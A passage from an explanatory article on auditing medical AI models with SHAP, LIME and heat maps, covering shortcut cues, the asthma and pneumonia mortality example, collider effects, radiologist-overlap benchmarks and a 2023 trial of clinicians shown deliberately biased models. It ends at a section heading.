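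They also covered parts of the images to test whether the patterns affected the models' predictions. For a vision transformer on chest X-rays, covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups by 7.3 percentage points and slightly raised overall accuracy. Doing the same on the tissue images widened the gap by 8 to 10 points. The centres' slides may differ in staining and scanner settings, which affect the whole image, so no single region contains the shortcut.

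This method, too, tests one named attribute at a time and needs two extra models. The researchers suggest first using programs that search for groups of images with unusually high error rates, then testing the attributes those groups share. They also warn that a highlighted region does not prove cause. A region can count towards the shortcut pattern because the audited model and the attribute model both gave it less weight than expected.

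### What a clean audit says about unsuspected cues

If an auditor finds nothing suspicious in a set of heat maps, the model may have no shortcut, or the images may lack the cue it relies on, as Delzer and Bender point out. If a cue appears in 2% of images, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none with the cue. The auditor would need 149 images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

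To reveal a shortcut, the auditor has to include the cue and explain the class it predicts. The cue also has to occupy a particular place in the image, and the reader has to recognise it as irrelevant. A tag in the corner can meet these conditions. Blur, staining and scanner settings usually can't, and neither can sex differences spread across a chest X-ray.

A clean audit therefore shows only that, in these images and for these classes, the chosen method did not highlight any visible, localised cue that the readers recognised as a shortcut. This is some evidence that the model does not rely on an obvious tag or marker that appears in many of the images, but very little evidence that it does not rely on cues nobody thought to look for.

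The history of the training data is a better place to start. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing, so that experts can predict likely shortcuts. An auditor can use these details to list how positive and negative cases differ, for example in hospital, department, scanner, patient position or devices in the image. For each difference, the auditor can then generate explanations on suitable images and test directly whether the model relies on it.

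Testing the model at a new hospital can also expose cues that are missing from the list, because accuracy falls if a cue doesn't predict the disease there. But some shortcuts work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both their datasets. If either is linked to the diagnosis at both hospitals, a model can rely on it and still pass the external test.

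## Comparing SHAP and LIME results with clinical knowledge

External validation can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital, but a clinician may still notice that it makes no medical sense. Many studies therefore compare a model's explanations with established clinical knowledge. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a 2026 guide for researchers, recommends SHAP and LIME as ways of turning predictions into clinical insight. Some studies use both methods. For example, *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification* uses SHAP for the model as a whole and LIME for single patients.

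### Writing down the expectations first

A careful comparison has four steps:

1. Before anyone computes an explanation, clinicians list the inputs they expect to matter, the direction of each effect and its rough shape. For deaths from pneumonia, they might write that risk rises with age, that asthma raises it, and that both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous.
2. The auditor computes the SHAP values or LIME coefficients.
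3. The auditor compares ranks, signs and shapes with the list. LIME's default coefficients describe ranges, so the expectation must too, for example "creatinine above 1.3 mg/dL raises the risk".
4. The auditor records every mismatch, including expected inputs that received little credit.

The order matters because a clinician can find a reason for almost any result after seeing it. In *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a bacterial liver abscess would return after treatment. As patients' fibrinogen increased, its SHAP values first rose and then fell. Fibrinogen is a clotting protein that also rises during infection, and Zhang and colleagues suggest these two roles explain the curve. They call this a clinical inference that needs further research. But these roles could also have explained a curve that only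 rose or only fell, so it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the model.

SHAP rankings easily agree with clinical knowledge when clinicians have already removed the implausible inputs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, predicted calcium deposits in the heart's arteries. They began with 20 inputs that had documented roles in arterial disease, and a statistical procedure kept 13. SHAP ranked age, sex, hypertension, pulse and fatty liver disease highest, and the researchers describe age's top rank as biologically plausible. Because all 13 inputs had documented roles in the disease, any five drawn at random would also have looked plausible.

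Checking whether each input raises or lowers the prediction as clinicians expect is a harder test. If five inputs each have an expected direction, random signs would match all five with a probability of 1 in 32. Matching the shape of the relationship between an input and the prediction is harder still, provided the clinicians commit to a specific shape.

Even a list fixed in advance may not be independent of the model. In *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find reasons for preventive stomach medication in hospital notes. They compared its ten highest-ranked terms with 14 items from a national guideline. Two terms matched directly and seven indirectly, and the researchers marked "meniscus injury" as a possible artefact. However, pharmacists had used the same 14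 items to label the notes, so any accurate classifier would rank related words highly. The indirect matches were also loose. For example, "infection" counted towards sepsis, and "postoperative" towards operations lasting over three hours. In a more demanding check, two pharmacists read every misclassified test note to see whether the classifier was merely matching keywords.

### Agreement and soundness

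A model is sound for a particular use if the patterns it relies on will hold when a hospital uses it that way. An explanation can match expectations or not in either kind of model:

| | Sound for the intended use | Unsound for the intended use |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected explanation** | Cancer raises the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia | Low blood urea lowers the predicted risk, but most of the low values are zeros entered for patients without a test result |
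| **Unexpected explanation** | A large breakfast lowers the predicted probability of diabetes | Asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, in a model meant to decide who can go home |

The urea example comes from the pneumonia data analysed in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). High urea can indicate kidney damage, so doctors expect it to raise the risk. A SHAP summary plot with low urea values on the left (lower predicted risk) and high values on the right (higher predicted risk) would match that expectation. But most patients had a recorded value of zero, which meant that staff had not measured their urea or had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look well. At a hospital where results are often missing because the laboratory is slow, the model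 could lower a very ill patient's predicted risk in the same way.

Agreement with clinical knowledge is weak evidence that a model is sound, because unsound models usually rely on some genuine risk factors too. In an invented example, 140 of 200 models are sound, and 133 of the sound models and 48 of the 60 unsound ones produce the expected explanation. A model that passes the comparison then has a 73% chance of being sound, only slightly higher than the 70% it started with. Of the 19 models with a surprising explanation, seven (37%) are sound. A surprising explanation can therefore deserve more attention than an expected one and still be a poor reason to reject a model outright.

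### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

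Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that when researchers asked doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

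Acting on the rule would have been dangerous. The models estimated the risk of death under the care that patients had usually received, but an admission decision depends on the risk if the patient goes home. The records could not show that risk for asthma patients who had gone into intensive care. A hospital relying on a model that treated asthma as protective might have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because they were admitted. Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because their records contained the same pattern. Neither would testing at a second hospital that treated asthma just as aggressively.

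The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They could have removed asthma from the inputs, retrained without asthma patients, or changed those patients' recorded outcomes. They rejected the networks anyway because they had no way of finding similar problems that the rules had missed. For example, pregnant women might also receive unusually aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same association but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

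Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Their model added up a separate curve for each input and ten terms for pairs of inputs. It had an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive care explained these effects too, and proposed to investigate before removing or redrawing the curves.

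Whether such a model is sound depends on its use. Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as correct for a health insurer, which needs to predict deaths under usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

Had SHAP existed in the 1990s, it could have shown a negative sign for asthma in the neural networks, but someone who looked only at the top of the ranking might have missed it. Suppose asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.3 and one patient in ten has it. With interventional SHAP values and a representative background, patients with asthma get −0.27 and the others get +0.03, so the average absolute value is only 0.054. An input that half the patients have and that shifts the log-odds by 0.1 scores almost as much, 0.05. An auditor should check the sign of every input on the clinicians' list, however low its rank.

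Deleting asthma and retraining may not fix the model, because the records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly stand in for asthma in a new model. Redrawing the curve by hand avoids retraining, but someone has to choose the new value without data on how comparable patients fare at home. The repaired model may also look less accurate on the old records, because the pattern removed from the model is still present in those records.

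### Why a large breakfast can count against diabetes

An unexpected sign can also come from a perfectly sensible calculation. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test despite instructions not to. Their formula for the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. In this imaginary population, 15% of people have diabetes, and breakfasts average 60 g of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25 g. How much someone eats has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes.

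Now take three people who all have a reading of 130. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives these probabilities:

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Amount it adds to the reading | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 8 | 99% |
| 60 g | 24 | 21% |
| 100 g | 40 | 0.04% |

A breakfast with 100 g of carbohydrate accounts for nearly all of the rise in glucose above 85, so little of that rise can be attributed to diabetes. A good model will therefore lower its prediction of diabetes as carbohydrate intake increases, if the glucose reading stays the same.

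Glucose here is a collider, a variable with two or more separate causes. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from breakfast and diabetes, the causes, collide at glucose, their effect. Two unrelated causes become related when we compare only people with the same value of the collider. Breakfast is a suppressor, like age in the earlier blood-pressure example, because the model uses it only to correct the glucose reading.

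For the patient who ate 100 g, Martin and Haufe's version of the Shapley calculation works like this. It uses the conditional rule, so each step is a change in the probability of diabetes given what is known:

- Breakfast first: the probability stays at 15%, so breakfast adds nothing.
- Breakfast after glucose: a reading of 130 alone gives 17.7%, and learning about the breakfast cuts this to almost zero, a change of −17.7 percentage points.
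- Average for breakfast: −8.8 points.

By the same method, glucose gets −6.1 points, and together the two values account for the fall from 15% to nearly zero. Interventional SHAP would also give a large breakfast a negative value, because the model's output falls when carbohydrate rises and glucose does not. That value correctly describes how the model makes its prediction, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

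Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, treats the other inputs as if someone had set them from outside. If a doctor had fixed the glucose reading at 130, it would carry no information about either breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast would get zero credit in both orders. Glucose keeps its −6.1 points, so the two values add up to −6.1 rather than the full 15-point fall, and cc-Shapley does not satisfy the sum rule. It is better suited to studying how an input relates to the disease than to dividing up one patient's prediction.

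The method requires a correct causal diagram. Martin and Haufe could supply one because they had invented the example, but drawing one for dozens of hospital measurements would be much harder. The method also requires fitting two models for every combination of an input with a set of other inputs, and it does not work on raw images. Suppression does occur in images, however. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a classifier may use a watermark lying over an object to remove the watermark's effect, so a watermark may receive credit without serving as a shortcut.

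A collider can also reverse the sign of a real risk factor's attribution. In another simulation, Martin and Haufe predicted diabetes from glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). High BMI was associated with more diabetes, as doctors would expect, but its ordinary Shapley values were negative overall. This is because a high BMI partly explained the sugar measurements, which made diabetes less likely for any given measurements. An auditor whose list included "BMI raises the risk" might have rejected a good model.

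Comparing each input with the outcome on its own can flag possible suppressors without a causal diagram. In Li and colleagues' training data, the median pulse was 79 in people with calcification and 80 in those without (P = 0.39), yet pulse ranked fourth in the SHAP analysis. They suggest that pulse may reflect vascular stiffness or fitness. It might also be a suppressor, for example if the model uses a fast pulse to discount blood pressure raised by nerves. Differences between the sexes could also be hiding a real association, since 87% of the people with calcification were men. Looking at pulse within each sex and refitting the model without the blood-pressure inputs would help separate these explanations. However, comparing inputs one at a time misses those that matter only in combination.

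### Clinical papers that use SHAP as support

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted live births from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment. The woman's age and embryo quality had the largest SHAP values. They write that the model's focus on established factors supports "the biological plausibility of its predictions". Here is how their study compares with the two on calcification and liver abscesses:

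| Study | Use of the SHAP results | Main test of the predictions | What the caveats concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Age's high rank is plausible and fits earlier evidence | Held-out people from the same hospital: AUROC 0.771 | Attributions are not causal effects, and correlated inputs can share credit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clinical evidence supports mechanisms for all nine inputs | 107 patients from a third hospital: AUROC 0.904 | The results are associations, and the model has had no prospective test |
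| Fu and colleagues | Reliance on known factors supports plausibility | Later patients at the same centre: AUROC 0.712 | Changing a highly ranked input need not change the chance of a birth |

These tests measure how well each model ranks patients. The results would be the same whatever SHAP had found, so they don't test the explanations. The caveats are sensible, but they mean that agreement with clinical knowledge confirms little. If an attribution is only an association within the model, a plausible ranking of features can't verify the biological mechanism that the discussion then describes.

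Fu and colleagues' embryo score combines embryo quality with the number of embryos transferred, so its SHAP values don't isolate the effect of quality. The values rose with the five grades, from −1.16 for grade 1 to +0.42 for grade 5. The largest step, from −0.94 to +0.24, is between grade 2 (two embryos, neither of high quality) and grade 3 (one high-quality embryo), so both number and quality change. The study defines the score carefully, but its discussion describes the steps as improvements in morphological grade.

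Fu and colleagues have better evidence that embryo information matters. A model using only facts known before treatment had an AUROC of 0.693. On the same test cases, the full model, which also used information about the embryos and the transfer, reached 0.761. This comparison measures how much the added inputs contribute to accuracy, which a SHAP ranking can't do.

Causal language is a bigger problem when it becomes advice. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a system for heart disease models and report that its SHAP ranking, led by blood pressure and cholesterol, "aligns with clinical knowledge". They also showed clinicians statements that, for example, lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce a patient's risk by 15%. One clinician welcomed being able to tell patients what to change.

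Lowering the cholesterol value entered into the model may well reduce its output by 15%, but whether treatment would reduce the patient's risk by that much has to be tested in clinical trials. If changes in model output were taken as treatment effects, the pneumonia model would imply that acquiring asthma helps patients, and the glucose model would imply that eating a larger breakfast does. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) separates explaining a predicted outcome from finding the variables that bias an estimate of a treatment's effect, and uses a different calculation for the latter.

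### What the comparison catches cheaply

The comparison is still worthwhile. At the speed reported earlier, TreeSHAP can explain a tree model's predictions for 1,000 patients in about 80 seconds when the model has 100 inputs. A clinician can then check the signs and curves for mistakes that tend not to show up in overall accuracy.

Coding errors often produce strange shapes in a model's curves. In the pneumonia data, the curve for heart rate was high at 10–30 and 125–200 beats a minute but barely changed in between. Caruana and colleagues found no heart rates between 40 and 120 in the records. Staff had apparently considered these normal and entered zero, as they had for 91% of patients. The curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86, which might reflect retirement or a change in how doctors treat the very old. Caruana later advised being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which almost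 always come from human decisions or policies. These curves came directly from an additive model, but a SHAP dependence plot can expose similar problems in a more complex one.

Data leakage occurs when an input contains information that would not be available at the time of the prediction. Suppose a model is meant to predict sepsis on arrival, and its top input is an antibiotic that doctors prescribe after diagnosing sepsis. The model may score very well on old records but fail on new patients. A clinician who knows the order of events can spot this from a SHAP ranking in seconds. Clinicians can just as easily notice reversed signs, which can occur, for example, when one hospital records smokers as 1 and another records them as 0.

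After a surprising result, the auditor should first rerun the explanation and, with LIME, try other kernel widths, because changing the width alone reversed a sign in the potassium example. The next checks are the input's coding, its units and when staff recorded it. If these are in order, the auditor can narrow down the cause by comparing raw outcome rates. For example, if patients with asthma died less often in the records as well as in the predictions, the model has learned a real pattern, and clinicians need to find out what treatment those patients received. If the raw rates show no difference, or the opposite one, the more likely causes are suppression (another input hides the association) or a fault in the explanation.

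## Comparing heat maps with radiologists' findings

Clinicians can say which inputs should matter in a table of laboratory values, and they can also say where the disease is on a scan. To use this knowledge in an audit, a radiologist outlines the finding, and the auditor measures how closely the classifier's heat map matches the outline.

### Three measures on one X-ray

In a hypothetical audit, a chest X-ray is divided into 100 equal squares, and a radiologist outlines a patch of pneumonia covering 10 of them. The heat map exceeds the auditor's brightness threshold in 12 squares, 6 of which lie inside the outline.

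Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both mark divided by the area that either marks:

IoU = 6 ÷ (10 + 12 − 6) = 0.375.

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the outline, here 6/12 or 0.5. Recall is the share of the outline that the map marks, here 6/10 or 0.6.

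The pointing game uses only the brightest point of the map. If that point lies inside the outline, it counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit. A point chosen at random would hit this outline 10% of the time. It would hit an enlarged heart more often, so hit rates for large and small findings are not directly comparable.

Chapagai and colleagues used a third measure, anatomical enrichment:

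E = share of the attribution inside a region ÷ that region's share of the image.

If the chest fills 50 of the 100 squares and contains 80% of the heat, E is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. An evenly spread map scores 1, and the highest possible score here is 2. Dividing by the chest's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If the chest fills 70 squares, an evenly spread map puts 70% of its heat there but still scores 1.

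The two measures can give conflicting results for the same image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, show a heat map for fluid around the lung that counts as a hit despite an IoU of only 0.078. They recommend reporting both measures, partly because radiologists disagree about the edges of a finding. The average IoU between their two groups of radiologists was highest for an enlarged heart, at 0.720.

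IoU also depends on the threshold. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) raised the average IoU of Integrated Gradients from 0.13 to 0.26 just by tuning the threshold on separate images. Grad-CAM's coarse grid also limits IoU. If a map marks one whole cell, its IoU with a square lesion half as wide as the cell can't exceed 0.25.

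### The earlier benchmarks

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two public chest X-ray collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

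They compared the maps with the output of a network trained specifically to locate the disease, and with the average of all the radiologists' marks in the training and validation data. This average is the same for every patient, so it shows where the disease usually is, not where it is in a particular X-ray.

| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
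| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over whole regions, was the only method that beat the average mask on either disease. The specialised networks had an advantage because they learned from the radiologists' marks, while the classifiers learned only from labels. Arun and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs to locate an abnormality should train a network to do so.

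Arun and colleagues' other three tests examined how the maps depend on the model. In the weight-randomisation test, a method passed if randomising the weights changed its map as much as switching to another patient did. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, the best localiser, failed on both, so it was among the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed when Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test. Arun and colleagues' standard is easy to meet for a method whose maps look similar for every patient.

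The repeatability test compared maps from two separately trained copies of one network, and the reproducibility test compared maps from two different types of network. On pneumothorax, structural similarity between the two copies ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for two copies of the specialised network. The best score between network types was 0.487. These results count less clearly against the methods, since separately trained classifiers may use different evidence.

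Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten conditions on 668 test X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined the conditions to provide a reference. Three others outlined the same conditions and chose the most representative point for each, and both their work and the saliency maps were scored against the reference. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best saliency method. For findings that the classifier had detected, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 26.6% below that of the three radiologists, and its average hit rate was 29.4% below.

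The averages don't show how widely results varied between conditions. By IoU, Grad-CAM was significantly worse than the radiologists on five conditions and significantly better on two (collapsed lung tissue and consolidation). By hit rate, it was significantly worse on seven and significantly better on none. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% by IoU and 66% by hit rate. Maps did worse on small, elongated and irregular findings, as expected from a coarse grid.

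Lesions may be even harder to locate with heat maps in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none highlighted the core of the lesion.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

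Saporta and colleagues' results for support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and tubes, are hard to interpret. The classifier identified patients with a device very well (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Perhaps the classifier recognised the devices, but Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse to trace such thin objects. Or perhaps the classifier relied on something else, such as signs that staff had taken the X-ray at the bedside, and the map showed this correctly. An auditor who assumes the first explanation will look for a better saliency method, while one who assumes the second may reject the classifier. The classifier may also have relied on the wrong evidence while the map failed to show it accurately.

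Overlap can't distinguish these cases because it compares the map with the radiologist's outline and doesn't test whether the map shows what the model relies on. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on the chest drain, a faithful map may get a low IoU because much of the drain can lie outside the outline. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that low lung volumes or a portable X-ray can also signal that a patient is in hospital and so more likely to have pneumonia.

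*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) applied nine saliency methods to 20 networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the optic nerve. The maps often gave most weight to the background and to the nasal and temporal sides of the nerve, which generally did not match standard medical criteria. Sigut and colleagues conclude that this mismatch may compromise the maps' usefulness as explanations. But the networks may have used the background, in which case the maps were useful because they revealed a flaw in the networks.

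To separate the two readings, an auditor needs evidence about the model that does not come from the map. Xiong and colleagues obtained it by editing the images. They asked six vision-language models whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding, and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer flipped when an image-editing program removed the finding from the radiologist's box.
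3. Its answer stayed the same when the program altered the rest of the image.

In the remaining 3,940 cases, the boxed area affected the answer and edits elsewhere did not, so a faithful map should concentrate on the box. For direct yes-or-no answers, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 0.34, 0.09 and 0.20 on the three datasets. The highest scores among the 11 existing methods were 0.39, 0.14 and 0.23. On two of the datasets, the top-scoring method produced maps so broad that they contained practically every box in full.

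Low recall would not prove that these maps were unfaithful, because a model may need only a small part of the box. Low precision is stronger evidence, because it means the map marked areas outside the box, where editing had left the model's answer unchanged. Even the most precise method on each dataset put only 60%, 22% and 44% of its marked area inside the box, so the mismatch was at least partly due to errors in the maps.

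That conclusion applies to a small and unusual selection of cases. Only 2.3% of the questions passed all three checks for one general-purpose model, and 4.9% did for a medical version of it. In many of the rejected cases, the model may have been wrong or used evidence outside the box. Some may have failed because the edit was unconvincing or the evidence was spread across the whole chest. The results also come from models that answer questions in words, so they don't show how often Grad-CAM is wrong about an ordinary classifier.

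Xiong and colleagues propose a replacement, MedFocus, which blacks out named regions such as the left lung or the heart and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls. It is essentially occlusion with anatomical regions instead of squares. Its average IoU was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the best of three older methods with tuned thresholds. Its IoU was highest, at 0.54, on the dataset its list of regions came from, and only 0.15 on the hardest dataset.

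A heat map can also overlap well with radiologists' findings without reflecting how the model works. The average mask scored better than most of the maps Arun and colleagues tested, even though it doesn't use the patient's X-ray. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps matched the radiologists' boxes better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained. Disease tends to appear in certain parts of the chest, so a method that favours those parts will score well whatever the model does.

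Even if a heat map is faithful and highlights the right place, the classifier may be relying on the wrong evidence there, such as the part of a chest drain that lies over the collapsed lung. The classifier may also misinterpret the relevant evidence.

### Can a heat map warn of a wrong prediction?

Many hospitals would still like to use heat maps to catch errors in individual patients' results, assuming that a map highlighting an unexpected area signals a mistake. Saporta and colleagues found some support for this, as their classifier's confidence correlated with the overlap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists' outlines (rank correlation 0.285 over all conditions). But part of that correlation was probably an artifact of the method, because their analysis of the full dataset blanked the maps of low-probability predictions, which gave them zero overlap. A false alarm also scores zero, because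 there is no finding to outline.

Chapagai and colleagues tested the idea directly with the DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer described earlier, which they had trained on X-rays from NIH. They ran both networks on 25,554 other X-rays from three sites: NIH, Stanford, and two Hanoi hospitals counted as one site. Each network checked for up to 12 findings per X-ray, making 303,768 decisions in all.

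A network flagged a finding when its score exceeded a threshold tuned at NIH. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the site and network, so there were many errors to catch. The maps also located findings poorly. On 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

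For each flag, the researchers calculated the anatomical enrichment of the map, using a chest region that software drew around the lungs and heart. They also recorded the margin, which is how far the network's score lay above the threshold. The margin is a simple measure of confidence and needs no explanation method. They then used AUROC to measure how well each number ranked correct flags above wrong ones:

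| Site | DenseNet: margin | DenseNet: enrichment | Transformer: margin | Transformer: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

Enrichment distinguished correct flags from false ones about as well as guessing everywhere except for DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. DenseNet's maps were concentrated on the chest whether the flag was right or wrong, with a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags at every site. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

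To test whether enrichment could still add anything to confidence, they fitted two error detectors on half of the NIH test patients. One combined the margin with how little the prediction changed when they mirrored the X-ray, and the other also used enrichment. They compared the two on the remaining NIH patients and at the other sites. For flagged findings, adding enrichment raised AUROC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

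For DenseNet in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC by 0.023. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. A hospital that had calibrated such a check before deployment would have made its error detection worse. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

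The most likely cause is the mix of findings. A network might flag only enlarged hearts, with an enrichment of 1.9, and hazy infiltrates, with an enrichment of 1.4. If most heart flags are right and most infiltrate flags are wrong at one hospital, high enrichment predicts a correct flag there, even though it predicts nothing among heart flags alone or infiltrate flags alone. If the error rates are reversed at the next hospital, high enrichment predicts a wrong flag.

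The real data fit this pattern. DenseNet's median enrichment at NIH was 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.44 for infiltrates. Enlarged hearts made up about 3% of its flags at NIH and 15% in Hanoi. When the researchers examined each finding separately, the median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

Differences in labels and X-rays may have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent false alarms there were probably real findings that the labels missed, and the heat maps probably highlighted those findings. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label. All the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH ones were taken from front to back.

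The study has several limits. Some findings were rare, with only 16 cases of pneumothorax at Stanford. The researchers did not try saliency methods designed for transformers or test whether radiologists could spot errors that a single number does not show. Enrichment is also a crude summary. A map over the wrong lung or a chest drain scores as well as a map over the disease, so a finer measure might detect more.

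Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used a finer measure and found a similar problem. They compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks with radiologists' boxes around individual findings, using the same collection of X-rays from Hanoi. Even when the prediction was correct, on average at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the box. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still marked real abnormalities more than expected by chance, so a radiologist who saw the map might accept the wrong label.

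Zain and colleagues' maps also marked findings that the networks had missed. For one network, the maps marked 51.4% of the missed findings, including every enlarged heart it overlooked. These results come from one dataset with coarse boxes, and the selection rule excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and collapsed lung tissue. One of the three networks also narrowly failed the weight-randomisation test. They therefore present their audit as an addition to ordinary error analysis.

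In Chapagai and colleagues' study, too, heat maps came closest to being useful for missed findings. DenseNet's maps were more concentrated on the chest for findings it had missed than for findings it had correctly ruled out. The missed findings were mostly near misses, which the margin already identified. Refitting the detector with local labels, however, made enrichment useful for missed findings, raising the AUROC by 0.03 for DenseNet and 0.05 for the transformer at Stanford.

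However, a hospital with enough labelled cases to do this would do better to use them to reset the model's threshold, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. At Stanford, DenseNet detected fewer than 1% of patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42% at NIH, because the threshold was wrong for the new hospital. The model still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Chapagai and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's confidence. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet's flags cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps cut it only to 50%.

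## Having clinicians judge the explanations

A clinician looking at a heat map might notice errors that a single score for the map doesn't show. Several trials have measured whether clinicians who are given an explanation notice when a model is wrong.

### The 2023 trial of biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known trial in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause of a patient's acute respiratory failure.

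Each clinician saw nine cases, two of them without AI to set a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). Six came with a model's predictions, which were systematically biased in three of them (PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw heat maps with the predictions, and the rest saw only the predictions.

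Baseline accuracy was 73%. The changes from it, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased pneumonia model's maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Showing clinicians the maps recovered only about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

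The trial measured clinicians' diagnoses rather than their opinions of the model, so a clinician who noticed the flaw but then made the wrong diagnosis on their own would count as a failure.

### The gap between a map and its meaning

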